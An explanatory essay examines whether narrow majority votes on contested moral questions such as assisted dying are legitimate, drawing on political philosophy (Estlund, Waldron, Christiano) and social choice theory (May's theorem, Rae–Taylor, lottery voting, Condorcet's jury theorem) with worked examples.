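# Narrow majorities and contested values: when a close vote is legitimate

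## What a close vote is asked to settle

Majority rule settles a question for a whole group by adopting whichever option gets more votes. Parliaments, courts, clubs and national electorates all use it, usually without much argument about why the smaller side should go along. The argument starts when the vote is close and the subject is moral, as with abortion or assisted dying. The opposite rule would have passed if a few people had changed their minds, and the losers think the rule is morally wrong, not just inconvenient. Political philosophers ask what could entitle such a majority to bind everybody. Social choice theorists, who study mathematically how groups turn individual votes into collective decisions, ask what properties a voting rule has and what a given margin can show.

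Suppose that 1,000 people vote on whether their public health service should continue to provide assisted dying, that is, helping terminally ill patients who ask for it to end their lives. They vote 520 to 480 to stop. Someone on the winning side can say that everyone had one vote, that more people voted to stop than to continue, and that the 480 should abide by the result as the 520 would have done. Someone on the losing side can agree with all of this and still reply that twenty-one people switching sides would have reversed the outcome, that dying patients have lost a choice they used to have, and that no vote count makes it right to refuse them. Neither has said anything false, and they are partly answering different questions.

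Real votes come out much like this. In September 2026 the British House of Commons rejected, by 286 votes to 270, a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales choose an assisted death. The same chamber had passed an almost identical bill a year earlier by 23 votes (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*). The government took no side, members voted by conscience, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not vote, to avoid influencing the result. In November 2025, Slovenian voters rejected an assisted dying law that their parliament had passed in July, by 53.43% to 46.57% in a partial count (Reuters, 2025, *Majority of Slovenians voted against law on assisted dying*).

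### Four questions about one result

Whether the ban on assisted dying is right depends on what a community owes people in their last months and what risks it may impose on people who could be pressured to die. Someone could answer these questions without knowing that a vote had taken place.

A different question is whether the health service may make the ban and enforce it, for instance by dismissing a doctor who ignores it. This is a question of legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if it is morally permissible to make and enforce it, whether or not the decision is right. A decision has authority if it gives people, including those who lost the vote, a duty to comply. The philosopher David Estlund (2007) illustrates the difference with tax in *Democratic Authority*. A state lacks authority in the matter if its demand for tax does nothing to make paying a moral duty, and it acts illegitimately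 if it does wrong in jailing people who have not paid. Estlund's definition of legitimacy adds that the permission must come from the process that produced the command. That addition favours one family of theories, so the wider definition is a safer starting point.

Acceptance, finally, is people's actual willingness to treat a decision as binding, which surveys can measure. Much confusion comes from calling this "legitimacy" too, a habit that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, Weber used the word for a belief people hold about their rulers, while most philosophers use it for a standard that rulers can fail to meet even when everyone believes in them. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, calls the term "unfortunately ambiguous" because writers also conflate legitimacy with authority.

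The four do not always occur together in practice. Imagine that the 1,000 had voted 520 to 480 to keep the service, and that its director, sincerely convinced that assisted dying is wrong, swapped the totals. If the director is correct about assisted dying, the ban is right, but the director still was not entitled to impose it. Both sides may comply for years if nobody discovers the fraud, so acceptance does not prove legitimacy. Acceptance can also fail when nothing else is wrong. Some doctors may secretly continue to provide assisted dying even after an honest vote that creates a duty to stop.

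A decision can be wrong and still legitimate. Estlund's model is the jury, which sometimes convicts an innocent person even in a properly conducted trial. He thinks that, within limits, the jailer still has a duty not to free that person, and that private citizens have a duty not to punish someone the jury has cleared. In *On Killing Government Agents in Self-Defense*, the philosopher Jason Brennan discusses Estlund's case of a jailer who knows that an embezzler of $1,000 has been sentenced to twenty years when anything over five is indefensible. Estlund holds that the jailer should normally carry out the sentence, while Brennan holds that a jailer who is under no duress must release the prisoner after five years.

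Permission to enforce can also exist without a duty to comply, and vice versa. Brennan's example is a boxing match, in which each boxer may punch the other but neither has a duty to stand still and be hit. Similarly, the health service might be entitled to dismiss a doctor who goes on helping patients to die, while the doctor does nothing wrong by continuing. Applbaum (2010), in *Legitimacy without the Duty to Obey*, argues that a view of this sort is coherent and uses it to make sense of civil disobedience against laws that are legitimate but unjust. Estlund illustrates the reverse with someone who has had a great deal of help from a neighbour and would be wrong to refuse to help clean the neighbour's garage. That person has a duty to follow the neighbour's instructions, but the neighbour may not use force.

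So even if the service may enforce the ban, it does not follow that the 480 ought to comply. Philosophers disagree about how much more is needed to show that. Brennan reports that most philosophers who write on the subject now doubt that any government has authority over more than a few of its citizens, but the Stanford entry on legitimacy says that many still hold the older view that legitimate rule brings a duty to obey. Brennan adds that a government with authority in general might lack it for a particular law, so even a firm believer in democracy has to examine the ban itself.

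To comply with the ban, a doctor in the service must stop providing assisted dying. Most of the 480 neither provide it nor need it, and the ban requires little more of them than not obstructing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), some theorists think authority involves only this weaker duty of non-interference. The more usual view is that authority gives people a reason to do what a decision directs, whatever its content. A doctor who stops because she now thinks assisted dying is wrong is following her own judgement. The vote has authority over her if she ought to stop because of the vote, and if her opponents would equally have had to tolerate the service had twenty-one votes switched.

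That leaves her in an odd position, which the philosopher Richard Wollheim described in 1962. Hansson (1993), in *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox*, quotes his account of a citizen who thinks policy A "ought to be enacted", supports the democratic procedure, and then sees the procedure choose B. The citizen now seems to believe both that A ought to be enacted and that B ought to be. *Wollheim's paradox of democracy* argues that the two judgements do not contradict each other, because they answer different questions and draw on different considerations. The doctor can hold that the service ought to provide assisted dying, on the merits, and that it ought to stop, given the vote. Whether she *should* hold the second belief is again the question of the vote's authority.

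### What counts as a majority

The winners' claim that "the majority has decided" is also imprecise. A simple majority means more votes for a proposal than against it, however small the difference. A plurality means more votes than any other option received, even if that is well under half. The two can differ when there are more than two options. If the ballot had also offered assisted dying under stricter checks, and the 1,000 voters had split 400 for stopping, 350 for continuing as now and 250 for the stricter version, stopping would have won on a plurality even though 600 people wanted the service to continue in some form.

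A majority of the whole electorate is more than half of everyone entitled to vote, so staying at home has the same effect as voting no. Novak (2014) calls this an absolute majority in *Majority Rule*, a survey of the research. The absolute margin is a different measure, the winning side's votes minus the losing side's, which was 40 in the health service vote. A turnout quorum is the minimum number of people who must take part for the result to count. In an example Novak borrows from the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, a body of 100 members has a quorum of 51. If exactly 51 attend, 26 of them can pass a proposal that the other 74 members oppose.

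The same effect occurs in large electorates. With turnout at nearly 41% (Euronews, 2025), the winning side in Slovenia made up roughly 22% of the country's about 1.7 million eligible voters. A turnout quorum of one half would have voided the result, but Slovenian rules instead required the votes against the law to exceed 20% of all eligible voters, which they did. In the Commons, the Jersey Evening Post's *Assisted dying House of Commons vote* gives 639 as the number of members able to take a side when the bill first came up in 2024. The 286 who defeated it in 2026 would be just under 45% of that number.

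| Vote | Winners' share of votes cast | Winners' share of those entitled to vote | Absolute margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health service, 1,000 entitled | 52% | 52% | 40 |
| Health service, 1,500 entitled | 52% | 35% | 40 |
| House of Commons, 2026 | 51.4% | about 45% | 16 |
| Slovenia, 2025 | 53.4% | about 22% | about 48,000 |
| Vermeule's committee | 51% | 26% | 1 |

The losing side often cites the figures in the third column. Supporters of the Slovenian law can correctly say that only about a fifth of the electorate voted against it, but even fewer, about 19%, voted for it. The figures don't show what the people who didn't vote wanted.

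### Contested values and moral constraints

A close vote on a new bypass rarely makes anyone doubt majority rule. Assisted dying is harder because it involves a contested value, a moral question on which informed and reasonable people persistently disagree. The Commons debate, as Pylas reports it, included both practical and moral disagreements. Zubir Ahmed, a member who is also a cancer surgeon, said he is wrong as often as he is right when judging whether a patient has six months to live. More accurate prognosis would address that worry, and better safeguards might address the fear that relatives will put pressure on vulnerable people. But medical improvements would not resolve the moral disagreement. Richard Moth, the leader of Catholics in England and Wales, called the bill "wrong in principle", while Lauren Edwards, who had brought it back to the Commons, called the existing law too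 cruel and too unjust to stand.

Estlund argues that some points of view, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others, carry no weight as objections. The definition includes the word "reasonable" so that such views do not make a value contested. A question about a contested value can still have a right answer, and Moth and Edwards each think there is one.

A vote on a contested value often ends in a moral constraint, a rule that forbids a system to do something on moral grounds or requires it to. Many health service decisions don't impose such constraints. If the service votes to spend more on hip replacements and less on physiotherapy, the losers probably want healthier patients, as the winners do, but disagree about how to achieve that. They can ask for half the money back next year. A ban on assisted dying, by contrast, applies to people who reject the reasons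 for it. Compromise is also harder, since someone who thinks the practice wrong in principle has little reason to accept a rule that permits half as many cases.

A moral constraint also tends to govern later decisions. Once the ban is in force, managers write guidance for hospices, train staff and answer individual patients on the assumption that assisted dying is unavailable, without reconsidering whether it should be. The 520 have in effect decided many future cases. Sometimes a vote also legally restricts later votes. According to JURIST's *Slovenia rejects assisted dying law in referendum* (2025), the Slovenian parliament may not vote again on a bill about the same issue for 12 months.

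### Procedure, outcome, or both

Proceduralists decide whether it is permissible to enforce such a rule on a margin of 40 by looking at how people reached the decision, and pure proceduralists look at nothing else. The philosopher Thomas Christiano described the view as holding that, in democratic decisions, "the results are made legitimate by being the results of the procedure". On this view, a fair vote for a mistaken ban would still be legitimate. Proceduralists disagree about what the procedure must contain. Some require only a fair way of adding up votes, while others also require public discussion among equals before anyone votes. Their usual reason for leaving outcomes aside is that people in deep disagreement have no shared standard for judging them. To judge the health service vote, they would ask who was able to vote, whether each vote counted the same, and whether opponents of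 the ban had a proper chance to make their case.

Instrumentalists judge a way of making decisions by its outcomes for the people affected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, the philosopher Richard Arneson argues that only the rights or interests of the person subject to power can justify someone else's having it. If so, only the quality of the results could justify choosing one way of distributing political power rather than another. Voting is then a tool, and evidence about how well it works becomes central. One example is the economist Amartya Sen's observation that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. An instrumentalist would want to know how patients fare with the ban and without it. If this test applies to each decision separately, a mistaken ban is illegitimate however fair the vote, but if it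 applies to the institution's record over many decisions, a mistaken ban may still be legitimate.

Mixed accounts put conditions on both. Jürgen Habermas ties legitimacy to public deliberation, partly because citizens can expect deliberation to produce results of reasonable quality. Estlund objects to pure proceduralism that if only fairness mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election, since everyone would have the same zero chance of changing the result. He concludes that people value voting partly because they expect it to do better than chance. On his account, a democratic decision is legitimate and has authority, even if it is wrong, when the procedure that produced it is acceptable from every reasonable point of view and tends to be right more often than a random one. Applied to the health service, this would allow the 480 to be correct about assisted dying and still have a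 duty to comply, unless the decision was too unjust. Estlund says such a limit must exist but does not try to locate it.

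## The argument from equality for bare majority rule

Defenders of majority rule need not claim that a majority is likely to be right. Many say instead that simple majority rule treats voters as equals, and that this gives the 480 a reason to abide by the ban on assisted dying even if the ban is a mistake. In steps, the argument is:

1. The 1,000 people disagree about whether the health service should provide assisted dying.
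2. They need a common decision in spite of their disagreement.
3. Each person's judgement deserves equal weight in making that decision.
4. Only simple majority rule gives each judgement equal weight.
5. So the decision of the 520 binds everyone, and binds them as fully as a decision by 900 to 100 would.

The 1,000 clearly disagree, but it is less obvious that they need a common decision. They seem to need one because the vote concerns what a public service does with its shared staff and money, and many of the 520 think that a service they belong to should not help anyone to die. Some of the 480 might still propose leaving the matter to individuals, which was the policy that lost the vote. Doctors and patients who accept assisted dying would go ahead and everyone else would keep away, which is how many societies handle disagreement about religion.

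The need for a decision does not by itself justify counting votes. In *Five to Four*, an essay on why judges decide cases by bare majorities, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014) points out that tossing a coin would be quicker and just as decisive. When he says this to colleagues who defend majority voting as efficient, they answer that a coin would be unfair or would ignore the arguments, which shows that efficiency was not their only reason.

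### Why each judgement should count equally

Waldron's own reason is respect for people's capacity to judge. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, he argues that we give people rights because we trust them to think responsibly about how their interests relate to other people's, and that the same trust qualifies them to help make the laws. On this view, each person's opinion about what should be done counts equally, whether or not she has anything to gain. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes him as saying that giving votes equal weight "is a way of respecting persons", and so is more than a technical device for getting people to act together.

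The political theorist Albert Weale puts more emphasis on fallibility. People manage their common interests with limited knowledge, and nobody's judgement is reliable enough that others should simply defer to it.

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people must be able to see that they are being treated as equals. Citizens disagree about how to treat everyone's interests equally, and their views tend to be biased towards the interests they understand best, usually their own. No policy on assisted dying could therefore show all 1,000 people that the service was treating them as equals. Giving them an equal say in choosing the policy can show them this, because everyone can check that they have it. Christiano also uses this idea to explain the duty to comply. A doctor who goes on helping patients to die after the vote acts as though her judgement should override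 that of the people who outvoted her, and so denies that they are her equals.

None of these arguments depends on the size of the majority. If only 501 people had voted to stop, a doctor who ignored the result would slight them in the same way. But all three are arguments for an equal say, which people could have under more than one voting rule. Defenders of simple majority rule therefore need a further argument, which often relies on a theorem.

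### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, person i's vote, vᵢ, is 1 for one option (here, stopping) and −1 for the other (continuing). A voting rule f turns the list of votes, v, into a result, which is 1 if stopping wins, −1 if continuing wins and 0 if they tie. Under simple majority rule, stopping wins if the votes add up to more than zero, continuing wins if they add up to less than zero, and the two tie if the total is zero. The votes in the health service example add up to 40, so stopping wins.

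| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes | f(v₁, …, vₙ) exists whenever each vᵢ is 1 or −1 |
| Anonymity | It matters how many people vote each way, but not who they are | f(v) = f(w) if w is v in a different order |
| Neutrality | If everyone switches sides, the result switches too | f(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, …, vₙ) |
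| Positive responsiveness | If an option is winning or tied and then gains votes, it wins | If f(v) is 0 or 1, and w differs from v only because one or more votes have changed from −1 to 1, then f(w) = 1 |

These conditions force simple majority rule. Suppose the 1,000 had split 500 to 500. Anonymity means that only the totals can matter, so if everybody switched sides, the result would have to stay the same. But neutrality requires the switch to reverse the result, so it must be a tie, the only result that is its own reverse. If one person then switches to stopping, positive responsiveness means that stopping wins 501 to 499, and further switches in the same direction cannot undo that. So stopping wins at 520 to 480, and by the same reasoning continuing would have won at 480 to 520.

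The conclusion still follows with 1,001 voters, where an even split is impossible. Suppose an option with 501 votes did not win. Its rival would then win or tie with 500 votes, so by neutrality the first option would also win or tie with 500. One more vote would have to make it win with 501, which contradicts the supposition.

Under the rule the theorem supports, 501 to 499 has the same effect as 900 to 100, as the majoritarian argument requires. But equality supplies only part of the case for that rule. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, consider rules under which either side needs a large majority to win and anything closer is a tie. If each side needed 600 of the 1,000 votes, the rule would treat all voters alike and both options alike, yet a vote of 520 to 480 for stopping would count as a tie unless eighty more people switched to that side. Positive responsiveness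 excludes this rule because it requires a single vote to be enough to break a tie. This requirement has a practical basis, since the health service will either provide assisted dying or not, and if it carries on as before after a tie, the rule favours continuing after all.

Novak raises a different difficulty, about people who don't vote. She argues that equal votes guarantee equal influence only if a proposal needs the support of more than half of everyone entitled to vote. Few real referendums meet that standard, and Slovenia's did not come close. A majoritarian can answer that nonvoters had the same opportunity to vote as everyone else. Requiring a majority of the whole electorate would also violate neutrality, since every absence would help the proposal's opponents.

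### The Rae–Taylor theorem

The political scientist Douglas Rae argued in 1969 that simple majority rule gives people the best chance of getting what they want over many decisions, a benefit that is not part of May's theorem. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, supplied the mathematics. Suppose each person is equally likely to favour either option, votes are independent, and a voter gets a value of 1 if their option wins and 0 if it loses. Then no voting rule that treats all voters alike gives anyone a higher expected value than simple majority rule.

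Suppose Ann and two other voters are deciding whether to change a policy. Their votes can combine in eight equally likely ways, which the table groups by how many of the other two want the change.

| Ann's vote | Others who want the change | Probability | Ann gets her way under simple majority | Ann gets her way if change needs unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For change | Both | 1/8 | Yes | Yes |
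| For change | One | 2/8 | Yes | No |
| For change | Neither | 1/8 | No | No |
| Against change | Both | 1/8 | No | Yes |
| Against change | One | 2/8 | Yes | Yes |
| Against change | Neither | 1/8 | Yes | Yes |

The rows marked "yes" add up to 6/8, or 3/4, under simple majority rule and 5/8 under unanimity. Under unanimity Ann can always block a change she dislikes, but she gets a change she wants only if both of the others agree, which happens a quarter of the time.

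The comparison assumes that living with a change she opposed would be as bad for Ann as being denied one she wanted. Rae's voters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, have no special preference for the status quo. Under simple majority rule, Ann has a 1/8 chance of each outcome. Unanimity removes the risk of an unwanted change but raises the chance that she is denied a change she wanted to 3/8. Unanimity would therefore be better for Ann if an unwanted change were more than twice as bad for her as being denied one she wanted.

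For assisted dying this is a substantial moral assumption. Some of the 480 will think it worse to take a choice away from dying patients than to leave an existing practice in place. Many of the 520 will reply that every death the service brings about is at least as serious as any refusal. People who disagree about the policy will tend to disagree about how bad each error would be, so neither side can choose the voting rule by its own estimate without assuming that it is right about assisted dying. Treating the errors as equally bad avoids taking sides, but it doesn't show that they are. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which dying patients can reasonably deny.

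Independence is another assumption that real votes rarely satisfy. Members of a church or a profession often vote alike on assisted dying because they have heard the same arguments. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, examine rules that treat voters alike and never reward anyone for misreporting what they want. They find that simple majority rule is the best of these in many settings, but that in some settings with correlated preferences, another rule is better for every voter.

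Even when the assumptions hold, the benefit is small in a large group. With 1,001 voters, each has about a 51.3% chance of getting her way under simple majority rule, compared with almost exactly 50% under unanimity. The benefit is also smaller when the majority is narrow. The ban leaves 480 people on the losing side, and the opposite result would have left 520, so following the majority disappoints 40 fewer people. In a vote of 900 to 100, it would disappoint 800 fewer. Someone who supports majority rule because it satisfies more people therefore has much less reason to insist on it in a close vote, though the narrow margin doesn't weaken the case for someone who supports it out of respect for people's judgements.

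### Deciding by lottery

The claim that *only* simple majority rule weighs judgements equally is too strong. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome. In the health service vote, each person would have had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of casting the deciding ballot, and the ban would have had a 52% chance of passing. A coin toss would have given it a 50% chance however people voted. The margin also matters in a lottery, because each extra supporter raises a side's chance by 0.1 percentage points. With 900 votes, the ban would have had a 90% chance of passing.

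May's theorem does not show that lottery voting is unfair, because the theorem covers only rules that always give the same result for the same votes. Saunders argues that lottery voting keeps most of what makes May's conditions attractive: it favours no voter and no option, it always produces a decision, and extra support for an option raises its chance of winning. In one respect, it also responds better to persuasion than majority rule does. If a debate shrinks a majority from 90% to 60%, the minority's arguments were more persuasive, but the minority still loses under simple majority rule. In a lottery, its chance of winning rises from 10% to 40%.

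The obvious objection is that a larger group has a stronger claim than a smaller one. Saunders compares this to the debate about whether to rescue one person or five others when all six cannot be saved. T. M. Scanlon argued that tossing a coin would be wrong because the extra people in the larger group could complain that their presence had made no difference. That is a good objection to a coin toss, but in a lottery weighted by numbers each extra person improves her group's chances. The 520 could complain only that their greater number did not guarantee victory, and it is hard to see why equality alone would entitle them to a guarantee.

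Waldron replies in *Five to Four* that majority voting gives each vote more weight than a lottery does, while still weighting all votes equally. In the three-voter case, Ann's ballot decides a lottery one time in three. If people vote independently and are equally likely to go either way, her ballot decides a simple majority vote whenever the other two disagree, which is half the time. She gets the result she wants 3/4 of the time under simple majority rule, compared with 2/3 in the lottery. Her chance of being decisive, relative to the lottery, grows with the group. With 1,001 such voters, the other 1,000 split evenly about 2.5% of the time, so Ann's vote is about 25 times as likely to be decisive as in a lottery.

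This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The premise is now that simple majority rule gives each judgement the *greatest* weight it can have without outweighing anyone else's. It is reasonable to want votes to have as much weight as possible, but equality doesn't require it. A vote's weight also depends on how other people are likely to vote. If everyone knows that the result will be about 900 to 100, a single vote has almost no chance of deciding it under simple majority rule. In a lottery, it would still have a one-in-a-thousand chance. A persistent minority is in this position at every vote, and Saunders recommends lotteries only for such cases. He accepts that majority rule may well be better where majorities shift from one question to the next.

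Majority decisions also tend to be more stable than lottery results. Waldron observes that a second coin toss, even one held immediately, might reverse the first, whereas a majority is likely to still be there. Drawing a ballot at random is unstable in the same way. If the ban won a lottery on Monday, its opponents would have a 48% chance of reversing it on Tuesday, and so good reason to ask for another draw. Saunders suggests protecting each decision for a period that voters set in a separate vote at the same time. That would help, but a health service that has to train staff and advise patients would still have some reason to prefer a rule that would probably produce the same result if the decision were repeated.

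### Whether an equal vote is enough

The philosopher Charles Beitz questions the idea of equality behind this argument. Goodin and List quote him as saying that anonymity and neutrality together express one interpretation of political fairness, in which a fair method "should treat each person's preference equally". In *Political Equality* (1989), Beitz argues that this interpretation is too narrow. People can have equal voting power while a few of them decide which questions go to a vote, or while only one side can afford to be heard. His wider test is whether any citizen has good reason to reject the arrangements as a whole. Citizens have an interest in public recognition as equals, in protection against unfair treatment, and in debate that lets them make informed judgements.

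Suppose the managers of the health service had kept the option of stricter checks off the ballot, although many people wanted it, and had sent every voter a leaflet written by supporters of the ban. The votes would still have counted equally and May's conditions would still have held, but few people would say the service had treated the 480 as equals.

It may also matter whom the procedure is meant to be fair to. Waldron notes that unanimity in criminal trials is meant to be fair to the defendant, whereas majority rule in a democracy is meant to be fair to the voters. Dying patients resemble the defendant because the decision affects them far more than it affects most of the people making it. But the comparison doesn't clearly favour them, because the 520 can say that frail patients whose relatives might press them to die are in the same position, and that caution on their behalf means stopping.

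Majoritarians can accept much of what Beitz says. Waldron denies, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, that "any old bunch of people" may impose a decision merely because they outnumber its opponents. He says majority decisions make moral sense only under certain conditions, most obviously freedom of speech and association. On this view, Beitz has described what must be in place before a vote, and simple majority rule is still the right way to decide. A majoritarian can add that people disagree about whether a debate was fair enough, just as they disagree about assisted dying. If the losers could set a result aside whenever they judged the debate unfair, few votes would settle anything. Everyone can at least verify that a vote was equal.

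But a defence that relies on fair conditions is easier to challenge when the vote is close. If a misleading leaflet had won over thirty people in a vote of 900 to 100, the ban would have passed without them. At 520 to 480, the same thirty people would have decided the result, and the 480 could fairly say that they lost because the campaign was unequal.

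## What a narrow margin shows about which side is right

The argument from equality does not show which side is right about assisted dying. Some defenders of majority rule go further and argue that the 480 are probably mistaken, because more people disagreed with them than agreed. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1785 when this inference is sound and how much it depends on the margin.

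### Condorcet's jury model

Condorcet's model is easiest to follow for a jury deciding whether a defendant is guilty. There is a correct answer, and every juror is trying to find it. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, sets out the assumptions. Each juror has the same probability, p, of voting for the correct answer, and p is above one half and is the same whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The jurors are also independent, meaning that if we already know whether the defendant is guilty, learning how one juror voted gives no clue to how another voted.

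In the health service vote, p is the probability that a voter supports the ban if it is right, and also the probability that she opposes it if it is wrong. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, larger groups are more likely to reach the correct answer by majority vote on these assumptions, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is 0.51, the majority is right about 58% of the time in a group of 101 voters, 74% in a group of 1,001, and 98% in a group of 10,001. This is because the share of correct votes tends to get closer to 51% as the group grows, which makes it more likely to be above one half.

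Those percentages are averages over wide and narrow victories alike. Once the votes are in, people know the margin and can ask how likely *this* majority is to be right. Suppose that, before the vote, the ban is as likely to be right as wrong. If it is right, 520 voters judged correctly and 480 did not, and the probability of exactly that pattern of votes is p⁵²⁰(1 − p)⁴⁸⁰. If it is wrong, the 520 made the mistake, and the probability is (1 − p)⁵²⁰p⁴⁸⁰. The odds that the ban is right are the ratio of these two numbers:

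p⁵²⁰(1 − p)⁴⁸⁰ ÷ (1 − p)⁵²⁰p⁴⁸⁰ = (p/(1 − p))⁴⁰

Each vote against the ban cancels a vote for it, leaving a margin of 40 votes. The odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p))ᵐ, where p is each voter's chance of being right and m is the margin in votes. If p is 0.51, each of the 40 votes multiplies the odds by about 1.04, and together they bring the odds to about 5 to 1, an 83% chance that the ban is right.

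The formula includes neither the size of the group nor the winners' share of the vote. List compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously to convict with a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493 to convict. If p is the same in both, the divided jury supplies stronger evidence of guilt, because its margin is 14 and the unanimous jury's is 12. Most people would nonetheless trust the unanimous jury more.

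List also corrects Condorcet on one point. The formula above treats both answers as equally likely at the start, and often they are not. If r is the probability that someone gave the winning answer before the vote, the probability afterwards should be

r pᵐ ÷ (r pᵐ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ᵐ)

This amounts to multiplying her earlier odds by (p/(1 − p))ᵐ. In an example from the philosopher James Hawthorne's *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, a voter gives a policy only a 5% chance of being the better one, but is confident that the other voters are independent and at least 55% likely to judge correctly. If the policy then gets 519 votes out of 1,000, she should be at least 99% sure that it is better.

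Few of the 480 would accept that 38 extra votes should overturn a conviction they had held for years. Hawthorne anticipates this complaint and compares voters looking for the best policy to climbers finding their way through fog. Each sees a little from where she stands, and getting her way helps nobody if she leads the party over an edge. That is a fair answer to someone who trusts her own view merely because it is hers. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that each voter is 55% likely to be right. If the figure is only 51%, the same vote should raise a dissenter's confidence that the majority is right from 5% to about 19%, so she can still think it is probably wrong.

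### How the margin tests the model

So the 480 need to know p, and the vote itself is evidence of its value. The table applies Condorcet's formula to the health service vote at several levels of competence. It also shows how many standard deviations the 520 votes are from the number the model predicts if the ban is right. A standard deviation measures how far a count typically strays from its expected value by chance. These calculations are new, and the vote is invented.

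| Competence (p) | Odds that the ban is right | Probability | Predicted votes for the ban if it is right | How far 520 is from the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% | 505 | 0.9 standard deviations above |
| 0.51 | 5 to 1 | 83% | 510 | 0.6 above |
| 0.52 | 25 to 1 | 96% | 520 | None |
| 0.55 | About 3,000 to 1 | 99.97% | 550 | 1.9 below |
| 0.60 | 11 million to 1 | Over 99.99% | 600 | 5.2 below |

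The bottom row should make people suspicious of the model, even though it seems to give overwhelming evidence that the ban is right. With 1,000 voters and p at 0.6, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15.5 votes. If the ban is right, the model predicts about 600 votes for it, and a result as low as 520 has a probability of less than one in a million. If the ban is wrong, the model predicts about 400, and 520 is even less likely. The odds of 11 million to 1 come from comparing these two tiny probabilities. The sensible conclusion is that these were not 1,000 independent voters with a competence of 0.6.

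Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Democratic Majorities*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They argue that if 60% of a large electorate supports a proposal, then on the standard assumptions average competence must be 0.6 if the proposal is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. For the health service, the figures are 0.52 and 0.48. A doctor who still thinks the ban is wrong must therefore believe that the voters were slightly worse than chance on this question. That isn't hard to believe, since a slanted leaflet or a few frightening news stories could have caused it. After a vote of 900 to 100, she would have to believe that nine in ten voters were wrong. Majorities that large have made moral mistakes, but she would need a much better explanation of how it happened.

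Learning about competence from the vote can reverse List's comparison of the two juries. Romeijn and Atkinson argue in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* that someone who doesn't know p, and updates her estimate of it from the votes, should consider the size of the jury as well as the margin. Suppose she begins by treating every value of p from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely. A vote of 12 to 0 suggests that the jurors are very reliable, and she should be over 99.9% sure of the verdict. A vote of 507 to 493 suggests that they are barely better than chance, and she should be only about 67% sure. For the 520–480 vote, the figure is about 90%. List's result is correct, but it applies only when p is already known, which is never the case in politics.

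### Voters who make the same mistakes

A close result in a large electorate may be due to low competence among voters or to votes that were not independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot does not make votes independent. Two people who have never met may have watched the same documentary about a hospice, or learned from the same tradition what a good death is. If the documentary was misleading, it will have misled both. When voters share such influences and one is wrong, the others are usually more likely to be wrong too.

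Hawthorne calculates how much correlation between voters reduces a group's reliability. If each voter's judgement is correlated with those of 18 others at half the maximum strength, the group is only as reliable as a group of independent voters one-tenth its size, or as a society made up of blocks of ten who always vote together. On that assumption, the health service vote is equivalent to a vote of 52 blocks to 48. The effective margin falls from 40 to 4, and if p is 0.51, the probability that the ban is right falls from 83% to 54%.

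Correlation between votes also makes it plausible again that the voters were highly competent. If they vote in blocks of ten, chance alone moves the result by about 49 votes instead of 15.5, so a count of 520 would not be very surprising even if p is 0.6. But the odds that the ban is right are then 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, almost the same as for independent voters at 0.51. The narrow victory is therefore fairly weak evidence for the ban even if the voters were well informed but influenced one another.

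The independence assumption gives absurd results in national votes. Opponents of Slovenia's assisted dying law won by about 48,000 votes. If Slovenian voters had been independent and each had a 50.01% chance of being right, the odds that the result was right would be more than 200 million to one. The assumption can also give conflicting results. The House of Commons passed an assisted dying bill by 23 votes and rejected an almost identical one by 16 a year later. If members were independent and each had a 55% chance of being right, the first vote alone would give odds of about 100 to 1 that the bill was right, and the second alone would give odds of about 25 to 1 that it was wrong.

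Holding the shared influences fixed can make the model's independence assumption plausible, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the assumption that people are more likely to be right than wrong then fails. Among people who have all seen the same documentary and read the same leaflets, the remaining differences in how they vote may well be independent. But while these people may be right more often than not across all questions, they will not be on questions where the shared evidence is misleading. The encyclopedia recommends a weaker theorem, which assumes that people are competent more often than they are incompetent. Under this theorem, larger groups still do better, but they no longer approach certainty. If the evidence available to everyone is misleading on one question in five, even an electorate of millions will get about one question in five wrong.

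### When one mistake is easier to make than the other

People may also find one of the two answers easier to recognise. List observes that jurors may be better at detecting innocence than guilt, and that many medical tests are better at finding a disease than at ruling it out. In the health service example, fear of abuse might make people favour the ban whether or not it is right, or habit might make them favour keeping a service they already have. Let p₁ be the probability that a voter supports the ban if it is right, and p₀ the probability that she opposes it if it is wrong. List proves that when p₁ and p₀ differ, the margin alone no longer determines the odds that the majority is right. Votes of 40 to 0 and 520 to 480 then give different odds, although the margin is 40 in both.

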